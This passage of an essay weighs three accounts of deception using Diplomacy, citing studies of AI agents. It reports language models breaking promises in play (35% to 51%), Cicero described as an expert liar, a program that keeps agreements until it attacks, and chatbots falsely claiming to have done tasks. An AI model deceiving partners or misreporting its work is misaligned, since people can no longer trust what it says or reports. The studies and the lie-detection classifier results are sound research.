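The case for leaving intentions out is older than these experiments. In the 1990s, computer scientists were designing standard languages for exchanging messages between programs from different makers. Most proposals defined the meaning of a message by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody could check whether a program was following such a standard. An outsider can't inspect a competitor's program, and even someone who knows exactly how a program works can't derive a unique set of beliefs and intentions from its design. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) applies the objection to today's language-model agents and concludes that a standard doesn't count as one if compliance with it can't be tested.

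Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create, each of which one party owes to another. He compared this to an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid. Similarly, clicking "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge whatever the customer was thinking.

On his account, a promise commits the speaker to three claims: that the action will happen, that the speaker intends it, and that the speaker can bring it about. Anyone who sees both the messages and the actions can check the first claim. An observer of a Diplomacy game could therefore keep a list of promises, such as Germany's promise to England to move to Sweden and England's promise to support Germany, and cross each one off when the player carries it out or properly cancels it.

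Later versions of the idea record more detail. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment by who owes it and to whom, what they must do, under what condition and by when, and what would release them. This detail solves two of the problems above. A timely warning could release Germany from the move to Sweden, and Italy would owe nothing unless its unit in Serbia was dislodged.

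Singh's argument gives a good reason to hold speakers to the public meaning of their words, but it doesn't show that speakers who fail to do what they said have deceived anyone. Singh himself holds that people who make a statement commit themselves to being sincere, and that a listener may sometimes detect insincerity, for example when speakers contradict themselves. He leaves sincerity out of the test for open systems only because nobody can check it reliably there. He also accepts that any commitment may be broken, and suggests that further rules could prescribe what the speaker must do instead. Those rules would work equally well whether or not we called a broken commitment deception.

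### Typing errors and forgetful programs

The mistyped order is the most obvious difficulty for this view. Germany meant to go to Sweden and learns of its own attack on Norway at the same moment as England, yet the order still scores 1. Wongkamjan and colleagues accept that such a mistake is not a lie. But they call the silent move to Denmark deception because England believed the message and gave up a unit's turn as a result, and the same is true here. If the effect on England is what matters, the typing error must also be deception, which is hard to accept.

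Errors can also distort statistics on broken promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play Diplomacy. One judge model identified the promises made by the model playing France, and a second compared each promise with that turn's orders, counting a failure to act as a violation. The share of promises broken, which they call the "betrayal rate", averaged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. The four models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

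Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most restrict them. Mistakes rather than deceit could explain at least some of the difference. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but supporting another unit requires a correct order, and they report that general-purpose models often get support orders wrong. A model that tried to help an ally but got the order wrong could therefore add to the betrayal rate just as a planned attack would. How often this happened can't be determined from the rate alone.

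Forgetting is harder to judge than mistyping. The Simple Deviator doesn't plan to break its contracts, but its failures aren't accidents either, because nothing in the program connects what it agrees to with what it orders. Its promises are therefore defective when made, even if it happens to keep them.

Tang and colleagues describe a similar defect in chatbots. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" makes what they call an empty commitment if it will not run again until the user writes. The Simple Deviator could make the moves it promises, so its promises are closer to what they call *unanchored* than to empty. A chatbot makes an unanchored promise when, for example, it has a reminder tool and promises a reminder but never uses the tool.

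In tests with requests such as reminders and callbacks, four small open-weight models made promises they couldn't keep, or falsely reported having done the task, in 46% of responses when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. Telling them the facts about their situation cut these failures nearly in half. Many of the failures seem to have come from missing information, which is closer to error than to a plan to mislead. These results partly support the broken-commitment view, because an observer can fault such a promise without knowing the speaker's motive. But an observer who checks how the system is set up can fault the promise as soon as the model makes it, before it is broken.

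### The defence from reliability

A defender of the view can reply that England cares about whether it can rely on Germany. If Germany fails to arrive in Sweden, England loses a unit's turn whether the cause was a typing error or a plot. Considering motives also invites excuses, because a player who has just attacked an ally can always claim to have typed the wrong order. The Sanctioning Agents accepted no excuses, and they took away most of the advantage of breaking contracts. The view is also easy to apply to Calhamer's players who say yes to everyone, because their orders show which promises they broke, whatever they intended.

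This is a good defence of England's right to complain, but a less convincing reason to ignore motives, because motives help England predict what Germany will do next. An ally who mistyped an order will probably keep the next agreement, while one who planned an attack may well plan another. Kramár and colleagues' programs could treat all violations alike because every violation came from how a program chose its actions, never from a slip. If players do make slips, punishing each slip for the rest of the game could destroy useful alliances.

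The Learned Deviator is an even greater problem for this defence because it keeps every commitment until it attacks. A partner who judged it only by its broken commitments would trust it completely on the turn before the attack. To predict the attack, the partner would need to know the rule that determines when the program breaks a commitment, and that is much like knowing its intentions.

It is therefore better to count broken commitments without calling them deception. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of language models in repeated games, does roughly this by reporting separately how often an agent's action differs from its announcement and how often the announcement differs from the agent's private plan. A broken commitment entitles England to complain, and perhaps to find another ally, but it is not enough to support an accusation of deception.

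### How the five cases come out

The table compares the broken-commitment test with the view that a false promise requires an insincere intention.

| Case | Germany's order | Broken commitment? | Insincere promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned stab | Norway | Yes | Yes |
| Silent change of mind | Denmark | Yes | No |
| Insincere promise that is kept | Sweden | No | Yes |
| Mistyped order | Norway | Yes | No |
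| Disbelieved promise | Norway | Yes | Yes |

If a broken commitment is enough for deception, Germany deceives England in every case except the one where it keeps its promise. This is clearly right for the planned stab, but on this view the same attack would still be deception if Germany had thought of it only while writing its orders.

The best case for this view over its rival is one in which a player changes its mind and doesn't say so. Germany could have warned England but didn't, and England wasted a turn. But Germany's fault was failing to warn England, which the formula doesn't measure. Without a rule for withdrawn commitments, Germany would get the same score even if it had warned England in time.

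On this view, Germany was deceptive when it mistyped its order, even though the mistake surprised Germany too. The view also implies that Germany deceived England with the promise that England never believed.

On this view, the insincere promise that Germany keeps doesn't count as deception. Suppose England later found a note showing that Germany was planning to attack Norway when it promised to go to Sweden. England would probably feel deceived and trust Germany less from then on, but the view implies that England would have nothing to complain about.

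## The view that deception depends on the effect on the listener

England would feel deceived on finding such a note because Germany had led it to believe something false. A third view defines deception by this effect on the listener, as long as the effect isn't accidental. Most versions rule out accidents by requiring that the speaker benefit from the false belief. They don't require an intention to deceive, so they can cover animals and computer programs as well as people.

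### False beliefs as a means

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. We usually explain human deception by what the speaker believed and wanted, but Park and colleagues think it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and wants. They don't want work on the risks to wait for an answer, so they look for regular patterns of behaviour that tend to produce false beliefs. One of their examples is Cicero, which they call an expert liar.

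The word "systematically" excludes honest mistakes, but it also makes the definition hard to apply to a single message. To classify Germany's promise to go to Sweden as deceptive, an observer would need to see many of Germany's promises and find that they tend to mislead people when Germany has something to gain.

The definition can also cover too much. Park and colleagues include language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, because these models learned to imitate human text rather than to say what is true. Yet they judge behaviour by whether we would call it deceptive in a human, and we wouldn't say that of someone who had picked up the same myth and repeated it. Their phrase "as a means" should exclude this case. A listener's false belief about arthritis doesn't help a model imitate text, whereas England's false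 belief about Sweden may help Germany take Norway.

### Signals that pay

Biologists faced the problem of defining deception without relying on intentions before computer scientists did. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, although a firefly presumably has no intentions about what another firefly believes.

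Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005) fits such cases. Deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. A bird deceives others if it gives an alarm call when there is no predator and then eats the food they leave behind as they flee. Without the benefit condition, a bird that called because it mistook a shadow for a hawk would also be a deceiver. Searcy and Nowicki set mental states aside because a false alarm has the same benefits and harms whether or not the caller can form an intention.

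In Diplomacy, the signal is Germany's message, and the response is whatever England does because it expects the German fleet in Sweden. If Germany instead attacks Norway and benefits from England's response, Germany has deceived England.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms restated the idea in terms of probability in 2010. Fallis and Lewis quote and criticise his definition in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. Under this definition, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender also sends such misinformation systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

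This allows a speaker to deceive someone who is never fully convinced. Suppose England thinks at first that Germany is as likely to attack Norway as to go to Sweden, and the promise lowers its estimate of an attack from 50% to 20%. Skyrms measures the information that a message *m* carries about a state *q* as

I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*)],

where P(*q*) is the probability before the message and P(*q* | *m*) the probability after it. Here that is log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −1.3 bits. The negative sign means that, if Germany is in fact going to attack, the promise has moved England away from the truth.

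### Lies that don't deceive and truths that do

If deception is an effect on the listener, lying and deception can each occur without the other. The economist Joel Sobel defines them separately in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020). A *lie* is a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, regardless of its effect on the listener. A message is *deceptive* if the speaker could have sent another that would have left the listener with more accurate beliefs. It is *damaging* if another message would have led the listener to a better decision. A *bluff* is a deceptive message that the speaker would not have chosen if the listener had already known the truth.

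Sobel also defines one set of beliefs as closer to the truth than a second if the second is a mixture of the first and beliefs that give the truth no chance. Suppose again that Germany is going to attack Norway. England would put the chance of that attack at 50% if Germany said nothing, but at 20% after the promise. Mixing 40% of England's beliefs after silence with 60% of certainty that Germany will attack Sweden gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for Norway and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8 for Sweden. These are England's beliefs after the promise, so the promise is deceptive because silence would have left England closer to the truth.

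If Germany is about to attack Norway, it could have the same effect on England without lying. It might write, "Sweden is wide open, and I'd love to have it." Both statements could be true, and England would probably conclude that Germany's fleet was going to Sweden. Researchers call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering."

Puffery is the reverse case, in which someone lies without deceiving. Sellers exaggerate the quality of their products and referees exaggerate the abilities of job candidates, but readers who expect this and discount it still form accurate beliefs. The same could happen with Calhamer's players who say yes to everyone. Once the others know this habit, they learn nothing from a "yes", and Sobel points out that a message can't deceive a listener whose beliefs would be the same whatever the speaker said.

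### Offers that are too good to be true

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gains and losses to build a program that warns Diplomacy players about suspicious proposals. The program first translates a message into the orders that the sender requests and promises. It then compares several ways the turn could go, using the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do under a given set of orders.

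England made the offer in the running example, but we treat the proposal as Germany's own because Germany accepted it. *â*ᴇ stands for the orders England gives if it goes along with the deal, and *a*ᴇ for the orders it would give otherwise. *â*ɢ is Germany's promised move to Sweden, and *a*ɢ is the order it might give instead, an attack on Norway. The value of a turn is *u*ᴇ for England and *u*ɢ for Germany, with England's orders listed first in both.

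*Bait* is what England expects to gain by accepting the deal if Germany keeps its word:

Bait = *u*ᴇ(*â*ᴇ, *â*ɢ) − *u*ᴇ(*a*ᴇ, *â*ɢ)

*Switch* is what England loses if it accepts and Germany betrays it:

Switch = *u*ᴇ(*â*ᴇ, *â*ɢ) − *u*ᴇ(*â*ᴇ, *a*ɢ)

*Edge* is what a Germany that attacks gains from England's having accepted:

Edge = *u*ɢ(*â*ᴇ, *a*ɢ) − *u*ɢ(*a*ᴇ, *a*ɢ)

Suppose Germany has a second fleet that can support an attack on Norway. England had planned to guard Norway with another of its fleets, which would stop the attack. If England trusts Germany, it will send that fleet elsewhere. The values in this table are invented.

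| England's orders | Germany's order | Value to England | Value to Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the deal | Sweden | 30 | 31 |
| Guard Norway | Sweden | 24 | 28 |
| Accept the deal | Norway | 18 | 35 |
| Guard Norway | Norway | 23 | 27 |

Bait is 30 − 24 = 6, Switch is 30 − 18 = 12, and Edge is 35 − 27 = 8. All three are positive, so the offer is attractive to England, dangerous to England if false, and useful to Germany if it plans to attack.

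Edge measures what Germany gains from England's trust. Bait, Switch and Edge all leave out what Germany gains by breaking its word, which is 35 − 31 = 4 in the table. If a kept agreement were worth 38 to Germany instead of 31, Germany would do better to go to Sweden, but none of the three quantities would change.

The three numbers would also be the same if Germany made the promise in good faith, because they depend on the position and on what the players might do. They measure an opportunity for deception. To judge whether a sender is taking that opportunity, the program passes the numbers to a small neural network, together with a numerical summary of the message's wording.

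### The test on 1,000 messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained and tested the program on messages from twelve games between people, where senders had marked their own lies. The test used 1,000 messages, including 80 lies. In the table, precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
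| Bait, Switch and Edge with the message's wording | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| The same, with hand-corrected translations into orders | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, asked whether the sender is being deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparing predicted orders with the message | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Earlier neural network | 26.3% | 17.1% |

The two Llama methods used a small version of Meta's Llama language model and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. The second method flagged a message when at least as many of the predicted orders conflicted with it as agreed with it.

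The program flagged only 20 messages and was right about 19 of them, but it missed 61 lies. Asking Llama directly caught more than half the lies but raised 412 false alarms. Since 8% of the messages were lies, flagging messages at random would have been almost as precise as asking Llama. The researchers aimed to maximise recall, so that players would stop and think about any suspicious offer, but their program is better suited to giving rare warnings that players can trust.

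Of the 61 lies the program missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could translate into orders. People also lie in Diplomacy by making excuses or professing friendship, which gives the program no orders to compare. The one false alarm was a German promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word.

In a second test, human reviewers checked messages flagged in games from Meta's much larger collection. They agreed with 72.7% of the program's flags and 28.2% of the flags from the Llama method that compared orders.

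These results are good evidence that a classifier given a proposal's possible gains and losses can produce useful warnings, but weaker evidence about what deception is. The first test counted a flag as correct if the sender had marked the message as a lie, and the second if the sender's orders departed from the promise. Neither standard depends on whether the recipient believed the message. None of the baselines was the same classifier without Bait, Switch and Edge, so the results don't show how much of its success came from them and how much from the wording.

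### An honest error that pays

The benefit requirement, which is meant to separate deception from error, can fail because errors sometimes benefit whoever makes them. Suppose Germany promises England that its fleet in the Skagerrak will go to Sweden, and England would attack the fleet if it did not trust Germany. Germany means to keep its promise but types Norway in its order by mistake. Its attack fails, and the fleet survives in the Skagerrak only because England believed the promise. England's response benefited Germany and would have been appropriate if the fleet had been going to Sweden, which it wasn't. Germany's typing error therefore counts as deception under Searcy and Nowicki's definition.

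One reply is that a single lucky result is not enough for deception. Fallis and Lewis argue that the benefit matters because it can explain why senders keep misleading others. If false alarms bring a bird more food, it will tend to keep giving them. Germany benefited from mistyping its order, but that benefit doesn't explain why it made the mistake.

They add that Skyrms's test of benefit doesn't guarantee such an explanation. He compares what the sender gets with what it would have got if the receiver had known the truth. In one of their games, the sender gets 4 by sending a misleading signal and would have got 0 if the receiver had known the truth, so it counts as benefiting. But the sender could have got 12 by sending a different signal that conveyed nothing, so sending the misleading signal looks like a mistake.

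Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, drop the requirement that the deceiver benefit. People tell white lies to help others, sometimes even when it leaves them slightly worse off, and these lies still deceive. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, something is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or keep them from learning something, and it succeeds. A thing's function, in their sense, is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood, because that is why animals have them. A monkey that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms the others when it gives an alarm call, but the call isn't deceptive, because misinforming others isn't why monkeys have alarm calls.

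This is the best answer to the objection, but in human cases it brings back much of what the view tried to avoid. Artiga and Paternotte say that a screwdriver gets its function from its designer's intention. If a promise gets its function the same way, we have to ask why Germany made it, and the verdicts will usually match those of the view based on insincerity.

*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) argues that a person's behaviour can have the function of misleading others even if the person doesn't intend to mislead them. A Diplomacy player might agree to everything out of a habit that survived because it kept winning games, without thinking about misleading anyone on a particular turn. The account also fits programs such as the Learned Deviator, whose rule for breaking contracts exists because it won games. If the rule won games partly because partners were still relying on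 the program, the agreements the program was about to break had the function of misleading them.

### Compared with what?

To say that Germany's message made England's beliefs worse, we need to know what England would otherwise have believed. Skyrms compares the listener's beliefs before and after the message, but under his definition a true message can be misinformation even if it brings the listener nearer the truth. Suppose England thinks Germany is equally likely to go to Sweden, Norway or Denmark, and Germany truthfully says that it won't go to Denmark. England now gives Sweden and Norway a probability of one half each. If Germany is going to Norway, England is nearer the truth than before. But the probability England gives to Sweden, where Germany isn't going, has also risen from a third to a half, so the message counts as misinformation.

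Fallis and Lewis make this objection using the example of a ball hidden under one of three cups. Someone who lifts an empty cup learns something, even though they also become more confident that the ball is under the other empty cup. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the listener's beliefs less accurate overall.

They accept the awkward consequence that a predator's flash no longer misleads male fireflies once the males have adapted to the mimics, because the mating flash then raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion. Similarly, if planned stabs and sincere promises were equally common and England knew it, a promise might not change its estimate of the chance of an attack. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, respond to such cases by taking a signal's meaning from situations where sender and receiver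 share an interest. "Wolf" means wolf however often the boy cries it falsely. This explains why the predator's flash is false and why "I'm going to Sweden" would still be a lie, but it doesn't show that a listener who had fully allowed for the possibility of deception came away with worse beliefs.

Sobel uses a different baseline, the beliefs that the speaker could have produced with another message. This avoids holding speakers responsible for false beliefs that nothing they said could have changed. But it also counts speakers as deceptive if they tell part of the truth when they could credibly have told all of it. By that standard, a Diplomacy player who could convince an enemy of their real plans deceives that enemy by keeping the plans secret. Fallis and Lewis would say that the player merely keeps the enemy in the dark, which is closer to how people use the word "deceive".

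A promise gives the listener something to rely on, so it makes sense to compare what England believes with what it would have believed if Germany had promised nothing. This comparison treats a promise and a later failure to correct it as one piece of conduct, without counting every secret as a deception.

That baseline is hard to observe. Wongkamjan and colleagues take England's alternative orders from Cicero's own strategy, which may differ from what a particular human player would have done. In the earlier 24-game study, players entered their plans before talking. Those plans are better evidence of what they would otherwise have done, but they don't record what the players expected from Germany.

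### Verdicts from the listener's side

Germany's planned stab is deception if England's trust helps the attack, as it does when England sends a second fleet away from Norway. If a lone German fleet would fail whatever England did, Germany may gain nothing from being believed, in which case Searcy and Nowicki's definition would not count the promise as deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte's definition would, because Germany made the promise in order to mislead.

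Germany's promise is accurate when made but becomes misleading when Germany changes its mind without telling England. England ends up further from the truth than if Germany had never spoken, and a warning would have corrected the mistake. If deception depends only on the listener's beliefs, the promise and the silence together deceive England. If deception also requires a benefit to the speaker, Germany does not deceive England, because it goes to Denmark because of France and gains nothing from England's wasted support. If Germany kept quiet because it feared that England would exploit the change, its behavior would be deception under both versions of the view.

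If Germany makes an insincere promise but keeps it, whether the promise deceives England depends on which of England's beliefs we examine. England correctly predicts Germany's move and is wrong only about its plan. In Sobel's terms, the promise can be deceptive about the plan without being damaging, because England makes the same decision it would have made if it had known Germany's final order.

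The mistyped order accidentally leaves England with a false belief. It counts as deception only under a definition in which any benefit is enough, even a lucky one, and this is a good reason to reject that definition.

Germany does not deceive England with the promise that England never believes, which is also the verdict of the view based on insincerity.

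## The view that the rules of the game change what a promise means

England and Germany both know that nothing players say in Diplomacy binds them and that lying is an accepted part of the game, so perhaps England has no right to complain when Germany says "Sweden" and attacks Norway. This defence of Germany treats three claims as one. The first is that a broken promise *deceives* less in Diplomacy than elsewhere, because players who expect lies don't believe much of what they hear. The second is that it *wrongs* the listener less, because England chose to play a game that permits lying. The third and boldest is that Germany's message was *never a promise*, because the rules remove the commitment such words usually carry.

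Any of these can be true without the others. A man who always breaks his promises is still making promises after his friends stop believing him. People who pay to watch a magician form false beliefs but have no grievance.

### Whether the words still invite trust

The boldest claim has some support in the philosophy of lying. *Lying, Liars and Language* (Simpson, 1992) distinguishes liars from other tricksters because liars insincerely invite the listener's trust. Suppose Alice knows that Clive is eavesdropping and tells her accomplice Bruce that there are no police on the road. She is trying to deceive Clive but isn't lying to him, because she hasn't invited him to trust her. Simpson thinks the word "lies" has a different sense when people apply it to enemies at war. A general may hope to misinform the enemy but can't betray their trust, because the war has already made trust between them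 impossible.

Thomas Carson, in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), reaches a similar result through the idea of a warranty. He thinks that speakers normally guarantee the truth of what they state, and that a false statement without this guarantee isn't a lie. His example is a house seller who calls $90,000 the lowest price he will accept, although he would take $80,000. Carson thinks the seller isn't lying, because people don't expect negotiators to tell the truth about such figures. The dictionary definition would count the statement as a lie, because the seller is trying to deceive the buyer. His definition also implies that players who misstate their intentions in the board game Risk aren't lying. But he grants that most people have no firm intuition about Risk, and he wouldn't use it to test a definition of lying, so his verdict on the game isn't evidence for his definition.

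In Carson's clearest case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their intentions, and each knows that the other knows this. Under Carson's definition, they aren't lying, because neither guarantees that what he says is true. The encyclopedia points out that this definition seems open to the objection about notoriously dishonest people whom nobody trusts, which Carson himself raised against Chisholm and Feehan's definition.

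Diplomacy players know that any message *may* be a lie, whereas these negotiators expect a false figure every time. The philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses a more extreme case, in which the citizens of a totalitarian state recite praise that everyone knows to be false. She finds the case tricky, but it seems reasonable to her to doubt that they are lying. England, by contrast, receives some promises that are true and has to work out whether this player's promise is one of them.

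The usual comparison is with poker. Albert Carr began a long debate about business ethics in 1968 by arguing that business, like poker, has its own code, under which players don't owe each other the truth. The psychologist Paul Ekman likewise holds that a poker bluff is not a lie, because everyone knows from the rules that deception will occur. *Of Dice and Men*, a later critique of Carr, objects that he treats "games" and "poker" as interchangeable, although only some games involve bluffing. Diplomacy is unusual even among those games, because Germany is asking England to use a unit's turn on the strength of Germany's word, while a poker player who raises on a weak hand isn't asking anyone for help.

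"Nothing said is binding" most naturally means that the game will not enforce agreements. If it meant that no one could make an agreement, the half-hour of talks before the first turn would be pointless. On Owens's account, a speaker need only intend to take on an obligation and communicate that intention to make a promise, and players can do this whether or not the rules penalise broken promises. A group of friends could adopt a convention under which "I'll go to Sweden" means only "Sweden is one of my options". The phrase would then no longer be a promise, but it would also no longer persuade anyone to send support, and the players would soon need another phrase for making promises. Without such a convention, Germany's message is still a promise.

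### What cheap talk can convey

Game theory seems to favour the claim about deception. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) begins with Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who doesn't. The employer can offer her a demanding job or an undemanding one, and both want her in the job that suits her ability. Sally therefore has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her.

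This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. In another equilibrium, called a *babbling equilibrium*, Sally may as well talk nonsense because the employer ignores everything she says, and the employer is right to ignore her because she talks nonsense. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and in some games no message can be informative in any equilibrium. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), these include zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Nobody is deceived in a babbling equilibrium, because the listener's beliefs never change.

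Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd in a case like Sally's. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a message, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for messages about the speaker's own plans. A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. It is *self-committing* if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to do what the message announced. When Susan, who wants to eat with Roberto, tells him which restaurant she is going to, her message passes both tests, because she would gain nothing by sending him to the wrong place, and once she expects him there, she wants to be there too.

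In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that a message can pass one test and fail the other. In Farrell and Rabin's version of his example, Artemis and Calliope each choose between hunting stag, which takes two hunters, and hunting rabbits. Each cell lists Artemis's payoff first and Calliope's second.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
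| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says, "I'll hunt stag." If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But suppose Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if Calliope competes with her for rabbits. The message is not self-signalling, because Artemis wants Calliope to believe it whether she plans to hunt stag or rabbits.

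Calliope takes a large risk if she believes Artemis. If *p* is the probability that Artemis will hunt stag, Calliope expects 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits. Hunting stag is better only if *p* is greater than 7/8. Since Artemis would say the same thing whichever she planned to hunt, Aumann concluded that her message should not change Calliope's mind. Farrell and Rabin thought this argument had merit but suspected that talk would help the hunters anyway.

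In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) tested the argument on students in Barcelona, using Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten and two less risky versions. One player in each pair sent a written message, and then both chose. Of 330 messages, 315 announced the cooperative choice, the equivalent of hunting stag. Receivers acted on 94% of these, and senders kept their word just as often. Without messages, players made the cooperative choice 35% of the time.

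The result changed when senders had to commit to their own choice before writing the message and receivers knew it. Players then made the cooperative choice only 52% of the time after a cooperative message, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate without messages. The payoffs were the same, but the message could no longer affect what the sender did. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) also found such agreements fragile. Charness reports that in one of its games, where both players announced their plans at the same time, players announced the cooperative choice 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages.

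People therefore give cheap talk more weight than Aumann's logic allows, at least when they think the speaker hasn't decided yet. Diplomacy players write their orders after they talk, which should make Germany's promise more believable. But England can't tell whether Germany is still undecided or has already settled on Norway.

### Germany's promise to England

The invented values used earlier for the offer of support show how Germany's message does on the two tests. They give these results for Germany:

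| | England trusts Germany | England guards Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Germany goes to Sweden | 31 | 28 |
| Germany attacks Norway | 35 | 27 |

Germany does better when England trusts it, whichever order it gives, so its promise is not self-signalling. The promise is not self-committing either, because if England trusts it, Germany gains another 4 by attacking. This makes the promise weaker than the stag hunter's and closer to a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. When Charness ran that game as a comparison, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were defections.

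If a kept agreement were worth 38 to Germany instead of 31, the promise would be self-committing, and England could rely on Germany's self-interest. In a real game, England seldom knows which value is right. Germany would say "Sweden it is" whether it valued the alliance or was about to attack, so England has to judge from the board and Germany's past behaviour.

Messages in Diplomacy can still be informative when players share interests. All the players compete for the same supply centres, but two neighbours can both gain at the expense of a third. In its proposal, for example, England told Germany that a fleet in Sweden would help take St Petersburg from Russia, and Germany could check on the map whether England would benefit too.

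### Why lies succeed between enemies

People lie to their enemies even when their motive to lie is obvious, and it works. They wouldn't bother if strategic players ignored messages from opponents with a motive to lie. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies stationed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans had good reason to distrust what the Allies let them see, but they concentrated their defences on Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

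In equilibrium, the fake army shouldn't fool the Germans. If they could learn anything useful from it, they would use it to defend themselves better, and the Allies would do better to send an uninformative signal. Crawford drops the assumption that everyone reasons this far. Some players in his model follow simple rules, such as believing what they hear or assuming the opposite. Others are fully rational and know that the simpler players exist. A rational sender can then profit from lying, because some receivers will act on the lie. In some leading cases, rational players exploit the less rational ones without being fooled themselves.

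The same reasoning applies to England and Germany with the values above. Attacking is worth more to Germany than going to Sweden if there is more than a one in five chance that England will trust it. If even a quarter of the players who might be England take promises at face value, a calculating Germany should promise and attack. For England, trusting Germany was worth 30 if Germany kept its word and 18 if it attacked. Guarding Norway was worth 24 and 23 in the same two cases. England should therefore accept the deal if it thinks Germany has more than a 5/11 chance (about 45%) of keeping its word. In a group where most players keep their promises, a calculating England will accept and will sometimes lose Norway. It will have taken a risk that it judged correctly, whereas Germany would have deceived a trusting England that never considered the danger.

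A player who expects lies can still be deceived. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) gives another example, from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy road or an awful one. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the awful road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff, takes that road and falls into the ambush. The fires truthfully signaled where Kongming was, and they deceived Cao Cao because he expected a lie. Knowing that the rules permit lying may change which messages mislead a player without making that player harder to mislead.

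### How far players rely on promises

Diplomacy players do rely on what others tell them, because they need each other's support. This is reasonable, since senders marked only 8% of the messages in Wongkamjan and colleagues' test as lies. A player who treated every message as meaningless would lose a lot of accurate information to avoid a few deceptions.

Some of the best players say they lie very little. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion, says he came to realise that lying is usually counterproductive, especially for short-term gains. A double-cross may gain a player another fleet, but others will then be slow to trust the traitor or share information. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, says most elite players avoid lying during games because no one wants to work with a player they can't trust, but she adds that top players "pick their moments to be ruthless".

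These statements warrant some skepticism. By Farrell and Rabin's test, "I rarely lie" is not self-signalling, since honest players and skilled liars would both like their opponents to believe it. Nolen also notes that reputations carry over between tournaments, which gives well-known players a reason for honesty that strangers in a single anonymous game don't have. Still, both accounts fit Calhamer's advice to stab only when it will be decisive, and they fit the experiments in which programs lost most of the gain from breaking agreements once others retaliated.

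If Goff and Nolen are right, the claim that promises deceive less in Diplomacy is nearly the opposite of what happens in expert play. When most promises are true, players have good reason to believe them, so the rare lie does more damage.

### Consent to the game and consent to the lie

The remaining claim is that England has no moral complaint even if Germany's promise and deception were both real. The argument is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the jurist Hugo Grotius held that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely, and that people can give up this right by express or tacit consent. On his view, a falsehood told to someone who has given up the right is not a lie.

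Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, denies that negotiators in business have given any such consent. In his example, Zach, who is desperate to sell a packaging machine, falsely tells Abe, a regular customer, that other buyers are interested and that his boss won't allow a discount. They settle on a 20% discount, and Abe never learns that he could have got a much bigger one. Many people would call this normal bargaining. In one simulated negotiation that Sherwood cites, a supplier asked 96 business students directly how long a contract would last; 2% told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. Such figures show that negotiators often lie, but not that the people they lie to have agreed to it.

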